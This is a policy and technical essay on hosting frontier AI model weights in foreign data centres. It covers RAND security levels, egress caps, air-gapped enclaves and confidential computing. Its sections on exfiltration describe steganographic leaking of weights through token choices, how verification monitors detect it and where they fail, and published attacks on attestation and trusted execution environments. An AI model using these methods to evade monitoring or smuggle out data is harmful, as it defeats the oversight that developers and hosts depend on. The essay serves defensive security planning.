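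IAPS has recommended a phased standard that starts with current best practice and works up to defences against capable states. It argues that a common standard would let governments write security into export conditions and let companies prove their security to insurers and customers. Someone would also have to run the standard, and RAND has sketched several possibilities, including a government regime for high-risk developers, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. These are all aimed at developers, so a host would need a version that also covers the operator of a foreign data centre.

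### Matching the level to the model

The protection a host needs depends on the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave organisations to weigh the value of their know-how and its potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. For model weights, a workable test is who would gain something from stealing the model that they couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. That test suggests the following levels.

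| Model | Proposed level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, matched by open-weight models | SL3 | States gain little from it, but a leak still hurts the developer |
| Current released model | SL4 | States gain a lot from it, and a permeable network helps them |
| Unreleased research model | SL5 | It could speed up the thief's own AI research, and the host's users don't need it |

Even when a state could download an equally good model, the theft of an old model's weights could still hurt its developer, because customers may be paying for the model and the weights may reveal methods the company still uses. SL2 would leave the weights exposed to a dishonest employee, so SL3 seems a sensible minimum. A model with a dangerous ability that no open model has should stay at its original security level, even if it is old. Users' data may also need stronger protection than the weights, and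 the host's laws will usually determine whether it does.

The case for SL4 for a current model rests partly on RAND's estimate that a leading state can mount far more SL4-class operations in a year than SL5-class ones. An SL4 site should stop most of the SL4-class operations, which an SL3 site is not built to withstand. To steal the model, a state would then have to use one of its few top-priority, SL5-class operations on something that anyone can already query and that the developer will replace within months. Some states might think that worthwhile. If the model could give its holder a decisive advantage in hacking or weapons design, SL4 is too low, and the developer should offer remote access until it has an SL5 site.

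An unreleased research model is more valuable to a rival developer or state than to the host's public. A developer would normally move one off its own sites only if it rented foreign computing power for research, and its methods, code and training data would then go with the model. The SL5 draft addresses this situation. The host gains rent and some leverage, but its hospitals and ministries get no better service. A country that wants inference can leave unreleased research models out of its negotiations.

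These levels are rough classes and can't be read as probabilities of theft. Suppose a site stops 99 per cent of the operations against it, which many people would call "likely" to thwart an attacker. If a state tries five times in a year, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. In the earlier example of a site that earns $50 million more than remote access and puts $50 billion at risk, the developer could accept a chance of only 0.1 per cent. The site would then have to stop all but about one operation in 5,000, and nobody can test a building to that precision. An SL4 certificate therefore strengthens the case for hosting, but a developer could accept that the site meets the standard and still reasonably refuse.

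### Why the bar is rising

Frontier model weights are becoming more valuable to steal. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside AI companies, and less from selling access to customers. They cite OpenAI's forecast of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself. A state that stole such a model could use it to improve its own models. A country that receives only released models will have less advanced ones than the companies use internally, but the released models will improve too.

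Attackers are also getting better tools. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI makes attacks cheaper, lets less skilled people carry them out, and speeds up the development of attacks on undisclosed flaws. They also write that AI agents make fully autonomous attacks possible. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave an early example in which someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. She said people had until then considered this a relatively high bar for a model.

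RAND's 2024 security levels define attackers by the people, time and money they have. If AI agents can do some of the specialists' work, an attacker with the resources RAND assumed for SL3 may be able to mount an operation that used to require SL4 resources. A stolen model could also help with the next theft, since the thief could run it without the developer's safeguards. The work needed to reach each level could grow while the level's name stays the same, so a certificate from 2026 might mean much less in 2028.

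Sites may also have less time to repair known flaws. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's announcement and its first known use in an attack has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but they omit the unit, so the figure is hard to use. A decline is plausible, and it creates a particular problem for the most secure designs, because a site with fixed software and no outside connections is harder to attack but slower to repair. Its builders therefore need to include as little software as possible from the start.

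### What level have the developers reached?

Developers do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale. The most direct estimate comes from Thiergart, who works with their security teams. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, but she expected companies to confine weights to data centres soon.

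Anthropic's account from the same month is roughly consistent with this. When it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic described their security part as protecting weights against non-state attackers, which SL1 to SL3 cover. The measures included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on staff computers, and approval by two people for sensitive actions. A company can have some SL4 measures without meeting SL4, because each of RAND's levels requires every measure on its list.

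Both accounts are a year and a half old, and companies have worked on security since. Their progress depends partly on how long it takes to reach SL4. The expert whom the Harris brothers consulted estimated 18 months to two years or more, so a laboratory that began in earnest in May 2025 would reach it between November 2026 and May 2027, or later. The best developers are probably now between SL3 and SL4, with large differences between companies, but no public evidence confirms this. Outsiders may not learn of security failures either. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

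SL5 is further off. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the SL5 Task Force, acknowledges on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. The institute thinks that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they achieve it. Developers would then be keeping their most valuable models in buildings that do not meet the levels proposed above.

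A developer that demands SL4 from a host may therefore be asking for more than it has achieved at its domestic sites. It can still fairly require a new site to be more secure than its existing ones, because every extra site adds risk, a foreign site exposes the weights to possible theft by the host state, and designing security into a new building is cheaper than adding it to an old one. But it can't also claim that anything below SL4 is unacceptable for a model while it keeps the same model below SL4 in Virginia. If it believes that, it should move the domestic copies or improve their protection, on a schedule it is willing to show the host.

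A demand for SL5 deserves more suspicion. It may be a real offer for a specialised inference site, since RAND thinks a builder could start on one now. No published design meets SL5 for a general service to a country's firms and hospitals, and the developer doesn't meet it either, so demanding it for such a service amounts to a refusal. The host would be better off hearing that before it starts building.

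Outside pressure could raise the security level on both sides. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to business judgement. Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. A host government controls electricity and permits on its own territory, so it could offer the same incentives to whoever builds there without waiting for Washington.

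## Can a site keep the weights in when the network is hostile?

A host can't repair its national network before a developer decides, but it can offer a building that depends very little on that network. The building must keep the weights in even if an intruder controls the carrier and some of the site's own machines. The draft SL5 standard describes such a building, but much of its protection comes from cutting connections that a service for hospitals and ministries needs.

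### The enclave and the layers around it

The design by Thiergart and colleagues centres on the weight enclave, where machines run as little software as possible and block any program not on an approved list. Staff must test and cryptographically sign each program before it enters the enclave, and nobody may write or try out code inside.

Someone who controls the computer around an AI chip might misuse signed software to copy data out by running permitted operations in an order nobody planned, even if each operation is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues write that current chips lack a mechanism to prevent this. They suggest having the chip's firmware check the order of operations, or merging many small operations into a few large ones that engineers have checked as a whole.

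A developer may have several enclaves, each inside one building, but may not connect them directly by network. A wider research network surrounds the enclaves. On it, AI models can run experiments on code that no human has fully reviewed, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. This network can extend to other buildings, including a city office. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network.

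Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, following the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". Each device must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption hardware. These devices are the design's most direct protection against a hostile carrier, but it remains unsettled whether they are enough over long distances. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the protected area also run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted.

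The rooms follow American rules for places where officials handle classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Radio shielding and a filtered power supply contain the faint signals that computers give off, and the enclave's racks also sit in shielded cabinets. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and they enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in.

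The site can enforce the draft's two-person rule for operations on the weights by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is kept in the open, or within fifteen if it is locked in approved containers. A cluster running a model looks more like material kept in the open, so a host would probably need guards on the premises.

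### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An intruder who gets past all of this and controls a machine that can read the weights still has to get the file out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave the enclave. Hardware has to enforce the cap so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

A terabyte is eight trillion bits, and dividing that by the link's speed gives the time a thief needs to transfer it. The rates in the table are illustrative.

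| Rate the thief can use | Time to move 1 terabyte | Time to move 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 32 megabits a second | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 0.32 megabits a second | 290 days | 29 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that weights can be compressed far below their normal size. A cap based on the full file is therefore too high, which is why the right-hand column matters.

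Anthropic has limited outgoing data since May 2025. It called these controls preliminary and said they take advantage of the weights' large size, because copying that much data causes unusual traffic that security systems can block. It expected to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. The work also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. Anthropic's approach depended on detecting the traffic, whereas the cap in the SL5 draft would slow a thief even if the traffic went undetected.

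A software limit on transfer speed is weak because an intruder may be able to change it. Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early argument for upload limits, proposed cables that physically cannot transfer data quickly. It also proposed splitting the light from each fibre-optic cable between several monitors, some built from unrelated hardware, so that a thief would have to compromise all of them to hide how much data was leaving.

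None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. In Redwood Research's design, the building has one entrance, guards search and scan people on the way out, and nothing else ever leaves, including broken chips and drives. A host would have to pay to store or destroy broken hardware on site and could not return faulty parts to the manufacturer, as is usual.

### Why inference is harder to cap

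A training site can work for months while sending out very little, but an inference site has to send out answers all day. A large service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, sends out 32 megabits a second. The operator can't cap outbound traffic below that rate without turning users away, and a thief who could use all of that bandwidth could move a terabyte in under three days.

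A thief could not use the link's full capacity, because users would stop getting answers. But a language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, so someone who controls the server could hide data in those choices while the answers still read normally, a technique called steganography. If the hidden data made up 1 per cent of the traffic, a terabyte would take about 290 days to send out.

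The developer can check a machine for tampering by repeating its work on a trusted second machine. Software picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so a second machine with the same weights, request and seed should produce nearly the same answer. Unexplained differences suggest that someone has tampered with the first machine. The match is never perfect, because AI chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run.

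In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested this method on open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. For one of the largest, they cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 per cent. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Checking a finished answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating one, because the second machine can process all its tokens in parallel.

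Checking can cause too many false alarms. If an honest server set off an alarm on one token in 10,000, a service producing a million tokens a second would have 100 false alarms every second, and its operators would soon ignore them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a method that instead combines weak evidence from many answers and raises an alarm only when the total is very unlikely to be chance. With the paper's settings, an honest server has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever causing a false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on.

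On four open models, the method caught every run of an attack by someone who could not see the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. On one model, the method missed every version of this attack that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried, each over 250 answers, including one that leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At a million tokens a second, leaking a terabyte this way would take more than eight years. The researchers conclude that such leaks may be too slow for bulk theft of weights but can still carry small secrets.

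These results are encouraging for a developer, but either location for the trusted machine that does the checking has a drawback. If it is in the developer's home country, users' requests have to go there, which violates a host's rule that data stay in the host's own country. If it is at the host's site, it needs its own copy of the weights and its own protection, because an intruder who controls both machines can make their outputs match. The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while the requests, the model and the software resemble those used for calibration. A site that starts with civil servants' letters and later adds medical notes may need a new calibration.

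### Setting the cap and replacing the model

To choose a cap, the developer needs to know the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights, the share of traffic a thief could use, and how long the same weights will stay at the site. Suppose a thief can compress a terabyte of weights to 100 gigabytes. If the developer plans to replace the model every six months and wants a safety factor of two, the theft should take at least a year. The cap must therefore limit the thief to about 25 kilobits a second.

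If a thief could use the whole link, the cap would have to be 25 kilobits a second, or about 800 tokens a second. If hidden data could take up no more than 1 per cent of the traffic, the cap could be 2.5 megabits a second, or about 80,000 tokens a second. Checks that reduced the share to 0.5 per cent would double this to 160,000. That is still well below the million tokens a second in the earlier example, so a site that large would have to send out less data per answer or accept less protection.

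Many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing this reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. If four-fifths of the tokens are reasoning, outbound traffic falls from 32 megabits a second to 6.4.

Redwood Research proposed a more ambitious saving that runs copies of a weaker model, whose theft would not matter much, inside and outside the protected site. Both copies predict the same next words, so the site needs to send only corrections where the strong model chose differently. In an optimistic case, this takes a tenth of a bit per token, so a million tokens a second would need only 100 kilobits a second. A thief using the entire link would then need two and a half years to move a terabyte. The essay's author, who was not a security expert, called the possible saving very uncertain. He guessed that upload limits had about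 a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence.

A country that starts with a limited group of official users could accept a strict cap on outgoing data with little effect on the service. Suppose 100,000 civil servants and doctors each receive 10,000 tokens a day, or roughly 7,500 words. That is a billion tokens a day in total, or 4 gigabytes of text. Over six months it comes to about 730 gigabytes, which is less than the full file. If an attacker hid stolen data in 1 per cent of that text, getting the compressed copy out would take almost seven years.

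Replacing the model forces a thief to start copying again from the beginning, as long as the site erases the old model. A thief who needs 290 days to copy the weights but gets only 180 has about 62 per cent of the file, and parts of an unrelated new model will not complete it. If the new version is only a light update, most of its weights may be close to the old ones, which would leave the stolen pieces partly useful. Redwood Research suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together.

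The developer also has to consider the combined leakage from all its sites. If ten sites hold identical weights and each has a cap of one megabit a second, a thief with access to all of them can take a different tenth from each and finish in about nine days instead of 93. Rinberg and colleagues give a similar example within one developer's systems, where 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. A cap on each server would not prevent this, so the limit belongs at the edge of the enclave. Across countries, the developer could give each site a differently arranged copy, or set each site's cap on the assumption that other sites are leaking too.

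### What still gets through

A cap on outbound bandwidth protects the weights because they are large, but most of the site's other secrets are small. At one megabit a second, a one-megabyte file containing serving code or a patient's medical history takes eight seconds to leave. The cap therefore protects the developer much more than the people whose data the site handles. The safety of that data depends on the air gap, the encryption and the site's staff.

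A thief might also take the model's answers instead of its weights. One megabit a second is enough to send 31,250 tokens a second, or 2.7 billion a day, which would be ample for a rival training an imitation. An intruder could also use the model inside the site, without the developer's safeguards, for something like planning a cyberattack, and send out only the result. Redwood Research thought this was probably much less harmful than losing the weights, but still a serious risk. The site can reduce that risk by recording every request inside the enclave and comparing the total with what authorised users asked for.

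### RAND's inference site

RAND's August 2026 design starts from the job the site has to do, rather than adding defences to a normal data centre. It works down to the circuits and leaves out features the job does not need. It relies on three techniques to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data.

Partitioning divides the system into compartments so that an attacker who breaks into one does not get into the rest. Data passes between compartments through data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A diode is typically an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

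An inference site could use two data diodes, which are one-way network links, with one for requests and the other for answers. Normal network connections send confirmations back to the sender, and a thief can hide data in them, so the request diode blocks that route out. The answer diode stops outsiders from getting in through the answer line, but a compromised machine inside could still send stolen data along with the answers. That line therefore still needs a limit on how much data it carries and some checking of what is sent.

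The rules for passing data between compartments also come with mathematical proofs. Testing checks only the cases someone tried, while formal verification, which RAND proposes for the most critical components, proves that a design follows its specification in every case the specification covers. Formal verification is feasible only for small, simple designs, which is one reason to leave features out. A proof doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification, a fault the manufacturer introduced into the chip, or a bribed technician.

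RAND thinks builders could start today, but it recommends that they begin with detailed design and prototyping, so a host should not expect to order a finished plan. On paper, the design reaches SL5, largely because the data centre has to do much less. RAND acknowledges that the design's limits on connections, software changes and physical access make it unsuitable for general use.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a security consultant, made similar choices in slides they presented in March 2026. They planned a data centre as if it were a factory, listing each step of its work and removing as many as they could. Their design has no networking, restricts what can physically enter and keeps few people on site. The service is intermittent, so the design assumes users can wait.

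Emergency response, one of the uses RAND recommends, is an odd fit for a system that may be unavailable when needed. An isolated site is better suited to preparing flood plans or studying hospital capacity in advance than to giving live advice during a flood.

### What isolation costs the developer

Research is affected most. Engineers who develop a model try an idea, look at the result, change a line and try again, often many times a day. With a ban on interactive work in the enclave, each change that touches the weights has to be tested and signed. If that takes two hours, an engineer can get through perhaps four dependent experiments in a working day, however fast the chips are. The wider SL5 network reduces the delay by allowing quicker experiments that don't need direct access to the weights.

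Anthropic's plans show how uncertain the burden of isolation is. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices, largely to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had not focused on physical security of a matching standard, but it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. The two updates are consistent if inference is easier to isolate than research, as the SL5 draft and RAND's design also suggest. The October plan is more relevant to a host that wants only inference.

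Training across several sites is even harder. The sites have to exchange corrections to the model during training, and a full set for a trillion-parameter model at two bytes each is two terabytes. Sending it once through a cap of one megabit per second would take 185 days. Couriers would have to carry it on drives, and Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative example in which the sites exchange their results once a day. A host that hoped to rent out spare computing power for part of a training run should not count on that income from an SL5 site.

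An inference site with fixed software improves more slowly. Developers keep finding ways to serve more users with the same chips, and the site gets those gains late. If an update would raise capacity by 20 per cent and approval takes three months, the host goes three months without extra capacity that its existing chips could provide. Users would also wait longer for a repair if the model behaved badly on their documents.

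### Can an isolated site serve the public?

A site with a strict air gap can't serve the public in the usual way, because a citizen's phone has no path to the model. Screening the public's questions is also difficult. Under the SL5 draft, all data from outside, including these questions, must wait in a separate area until it passes screening for hidden attacks, and people review at least some of what the automated checks flag. With a million users, staff could not read even a small fraction of the flagged questions before the model answered. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.

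A closed group of users is more realistic. Defence and intelligence staff already work in shielded rooms on separate networks, and they could use the model from there. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a similar commercial product for American government agencies that runs on isolated systems. The product uses NVIDIA's open models, so the isolation protects the agencies' data rather than secret weights.

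For work that can wait, a site could move data on discs instead of over a network. A tax office could send in a day's documents and collect the results the next morning, and a hospital group could do the same with old records it wants summarised. The daily 4 gigabytes of text in the earlier example would fit on one DVD, which holds 4.7 gigabytes. Staff would have to carry out more than 200 full DVDs to move a terabyte, so using DVDs puts a crude physical limit on how much data can leave. A careful site would still inspect the contents of each disc.

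A site must be connected to outside users if, for example, a nurse needs an answer from the model during a shift. It could still have a small enclave, signed software, shielded rooms, a hard limit on outgoing data and a second machine that checks the answers. Users would reach it through a separate outer system that held no weights and passed only requests in and answers out. This design would not meet the SL5 draft, which prohibits outside connections. It could be a reasonable basis for SL4, the level proposed above for a current released model, if the host adds the remaining SL4 measures.

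For most countries, the connected site is the better option. It gives up some protection against the strongest operations, but a country whose hospitals can't use its isolated SL5 site may have paid for something it didn't want. A defence ministry could reasonably choose the isolated version, perhaps as a second, much smaller building.

### Which of the host's aims survive

Speed is the first advantage of local hosting to be lost, though it was a weak reason for hosting locally anyway. An isolated site that returns results overnight is far slower than a server on another continent. A connected site is still close to its users, but checking an answer before releasing it would use up some of the time saved.

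Both versions support data residency. In the isolated version, requests and answers never cross the public network. The connected site can also keep them in the country if the host runs the outer system there and the second machine is local. The tradeoff is that a developer abroad can't monitor for misuse without receiving records of what people asked. Filters inside the enclave can block dangerous requests, and the site could send the developer short counts of blocked requests that reveal little about any user.

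Broad public use is possible only at the connected site, and only within the cap. A government should therefore estimate how many people will use the model, and how much text they will receive, before it negotiates the cap, because raising it later would weaken the protection that persuaded the developer to host its weights there.

Hosts want local weights mainly for continuity, which a site with no outside control link partly provides. A foreign company or government cannot shut the site down remotely unless the developer builds a switch into the chips or the software. But if only the developer can approve code for the enclave, it can refuse to sign repairs and withhold the next model. After a political break, the host would have a working copy of an ageing model that its own engineers could not change.

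## Can protected chips replace trust in the host?

A secure building does little to protect weights from the people who run it. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read anything in memory, including the weights of a running model. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It uses features built into processors to keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's owner, even while a program is using it. In principle, a developer could then send weights to a host without trusting its staff, software or network.

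### From an encrypted file to a working model

Pattern Labs, an AI security company, worked with Anthropic on a design for this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists among its uses placing a model on a customer's own premises without revealing the weights. The central part is a protected area of the processor, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. The process has five steps:

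1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host, which can store them on ordinary disks.
2. The host starts a small program, the loader, in the protected area. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and of the software it depends on.
3. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a secret key of its own. This is attestation.
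4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the fresh public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts to answer requests.

The host carries all these messages but can't read the weight key, because only the loader holds the private key that decrypts it. Users can encrypt their requests the same way, so the host can't read those either. A health service, for example, might value this as much as the developer values protecting its weights.

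Attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the protection in AMD's server processors. A flawed loader can pass every check and still leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the developer and the host to be able to inspect the loader's source code. Each should also build the program separately and compare the results, since a party that built it alone could add something. If the key server still approves a retired loader with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version and break into it.

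The location of the key server affects the host's independence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it:

- The hosting company's own key service is the most convenient, but the company could then release the key to itself.
- A server that the developer owns avoids this, but it has to be reachable over an outside network.
- A key service inside the protected area can create the key there and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this option.

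Where the key is kept matters to a host that wants local weights as insurance against a foreign kill switch. If the developer runs the key server, every restart needs the developer's permission, so the first long power cut after a political break could end the service. Keeping the key at the site removes this day-to-day dependence. But some current systems have no permanent storage inside the protected area, so the key service has to stay running, and a complete loss of power could erase the key.

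### What the host can still see and do

The host still controls the electricity, the cables and the chips. It can stop the model, slow it down, hold back updates or destroy the machines. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run frontier models. Its white paper on its two recent chip generations, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists denial of service among the attacks that the protection does not cover.

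The host can also still see the size of the encrypted file, when requests arrive and how hard the chips are working. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, found that it encrypts the contents of certain commands to the chip but not the data describing the queue they wait in, and that proprietary components make the system hard for outsiders to analyse. The visible information doesn't amount to a copy of the weights, but it may help someone plan an attack. For that reason, Nvidia switches off the counters that engineers use to measure a chip's performance. It also restricts the server's management controller to general information about the card's health, which closes part of the most dangerous route from a weak national network.

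The host can also keep the encrypted file in case it later obtains the key, and erasing the running model won't reach that copy.

Confidential computing also does not stop the host from distilling the model. The developer could, however, write a limit on requests into the loader. Attestation would then show that the limit was in place, and the host could not remove it without failing attestation.

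A signed report also doesn't prove where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the two together, and none prevented an attacker from showing the client a genuine machine while diverting the client's data to a compromised one. The flaw affected a system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages. Encrypting the weight key to a public key inside the signed report, as in step 4, should defeat the simplest version of this attack, because the wrong machine couldn't decrypt the weight key. But the developer still wouldn't know whether the right machine was in the agreed building.

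### When the host owns the building

Confidential computing developed in the cloud industry, and its assumptions fit that industry. The *AMD SEV-SNP* guide explains that the company running a cloud server usually both keeps the hardware and operates the software that divides the server among customers. The protection guards against the company as operator of the software but depends on it not to tamper with the hardware. That is reasonable for a bank renting machines from Amazon, which would ruin its business by tampering with them, but a developer that fears its host cannot make the same assumption.

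The problem also affects Nvidia's chips, which rely on the processors beside them. AI calculations run on accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs, while an ordinary processor from Intel or AMD starts the programs and moves the data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) states that the GPU's protection cannot operate without protection on that processor. Thiergart and colleagues make the same criticism of Blackwell in the SL5 draft, noting that its memory isolation and code checks both depend on the processor. An attacker who defeats the processor, which is cheaper and more exposed, can therefore bypass the GPU's safeguards.

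In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on protected chips that uses a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard to observe encrypted traffic. They used patterns in that traffic to recover secret keys, including the ones that sign attestation reports. The equipment cost under $1,000, much of it secondhand, according to the security news site CyberInsider. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system, but a host already has that control.

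TEE.fail stole a signing key, which lets an ordinary machine pass itself off as a protected one. The attack did not read weights out of a GPU, but the key is nearly as useful to a thief. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack "also breaks GPU attestation", since Nvidia's system relies on the processor as its trust anchor. A developer's key server could then follow every step correctly and still give the weight key to a machine with no protection.

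The vendors did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. Thiergart and colleagues write more generally that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Nvidia's is a partial exception. In its white paper, Nvidia promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, including devices that tap a server's memory, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. But Nvidia relies on the Intel or AMD processor to protect that memory, and Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attackers with physical access.

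*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and an earlier attack, Battering RAM, to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can learn from the repetition. Fixing this weakness requires redesigning the encryption engine inside the processor, which a software update can't do. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, so the problem is solvable, at least for small amounts of memory.

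More attacks followed in 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes one that works against both Intel's and AMD's protection. The attacker, who again needs control of the server and a device on its memory, feeds old encrypted data back to the processor as if it were current.

*TEE Anchor* fairly points out in the vendors' defence that an attacker has to install a device inside the machine, which is difficult in a well-guarded data centre. That is enough protection for most customers. It is not enough in a dispute between a developer and its host, because the host suspected of theft also employs the guards.

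The risk grows with the number of machines, because one stolen signing key may be enough to obtain the weights. Suppose a site has 1,000 servers, and the developer's seals and inspections leave the host a 0.1 per cent chance a year of tampering with any given server unnoticed. If those chances are independent, the host has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one server in a year. The developer can reduce this risk by having its key server accept only the specific chips the developer has inspected, but the host has physical possession of those chips too.

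### Attacks that need no screwdriver

Physical attacks are of little use to an intruder who breaks in remotely through a phone company. Confidential computing should work best against this kind of intruder, but in 2026 researchers found serious flaws in its defenses against remote attacks too.

In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to extract, using only software, the secret from which AMD's first generation of these processors derives its signing keys. An attacker with that secret could make a machine running old, vulnerable firmware appear fully updated. A developer has to refuse that whole generation of chips, because requiring updates doesn't help when the attacker can forge the report that confirms them.

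In September, researchers published another attack on AMD's protection. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the project's own page, a malicious operator could read and change a customer's protected memory, or forge valid attestation reports, without touching the hardware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also describes Skyfall, another attack that exposes protected data.

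Manufacturers can often repair flaws of this kind with new firmware, and the key server can withhold keys from any machine without it. This protects the weights at the next restart, but weights already loaded on a vulnerable machine remain exposed until someone erases them, and a hostile host has no reason to erase them quickly. A developer therefore needs a second barrier, such as an egress limit, for the period between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

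### Chips built for a hostile owner

The SL5 draft's main chip requirement is an accelerator that protects its own memory and ignores the processor beside it, even when an attacker has full control of that processor. The best-known research design for this is Ascend-CC, from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich. It treats every part of the server except the accelerator as hostile (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, *Ascend-CC*, 2024).

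In one design, the server copies encrypted weights and an encrypted request into the accelerator's memory and tells it to begin. The accelerator first blocks the server's access to that memory, and it decrypts nothing until its memory manager confirms that access is blocked. When the answer is ready, the accelerator encrypts it with the user's key before letting the server collect it. If the server interrupts the blocking step, the confirmation never comes and the weights stay encrypted. If it interrupts the encryption of the answer, the memory holding the answer stays closed to the server.

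Closing the memory is not enough, because the server also supplies the list of operations to run. A malicious server could add an instruction that copies some of the weights into the answer. To prevent that, the developer prepares a cryptographic fingerprint of the correct programs in the correct order. After closing its memory, the accelerator compares the list it received with that fingerprint and aborts if anything has been added, removed or rearranged.

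Dhar and colleagues built this on an existing Huawei chip, the Ascend 910A, by changing its software and firmware. The changes generally slowed versions of Meta's Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by less than 0.1 per cent, because the calculations take far longer than encrypting a request and an answer. A very small model with short requests slowed by up to 16 per cent. Decrypting the weights adds time when the model loads, but at the prototype's top speed of 6.1 gigabytes a second, a terabyte would take less than three minutes.

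The results are encouraging, but the test was small. The chip had 32 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 32 such chips, and the experiments did not cover protected links between chips. Dhar and colleagues also left out side channels, such as the electrical signals a chip gives off, and their security analysis is informal. The accelerator holds the decrypted weights in its memory while it works, so someone able to open the package and probe that memory might still read them.

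Two more features address those gaps. The first encrypts the links between accelerators, which matters because a frontier model is usually too large for one chip, so its working data passes between several. Nvidia's Hopper chips leave these links unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts them for groups of up to eight GPUs, and VentureBeat associates the next generation, Rubin, with encryption across a whole rack.

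The second is tamper protection, which makes a chip detect attempts to open or alter it and erase its secrets in response. Banks' security modules have used the idea for decades, but a large AI chip is harder to protect because it draws far more power, needs constant cooling and exposes more places where data is readable. Thiergart and colleagues want the protection to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the small component that stores the keys. They also want it to start in the factory, because someone who altered the design there could bypass everything else.

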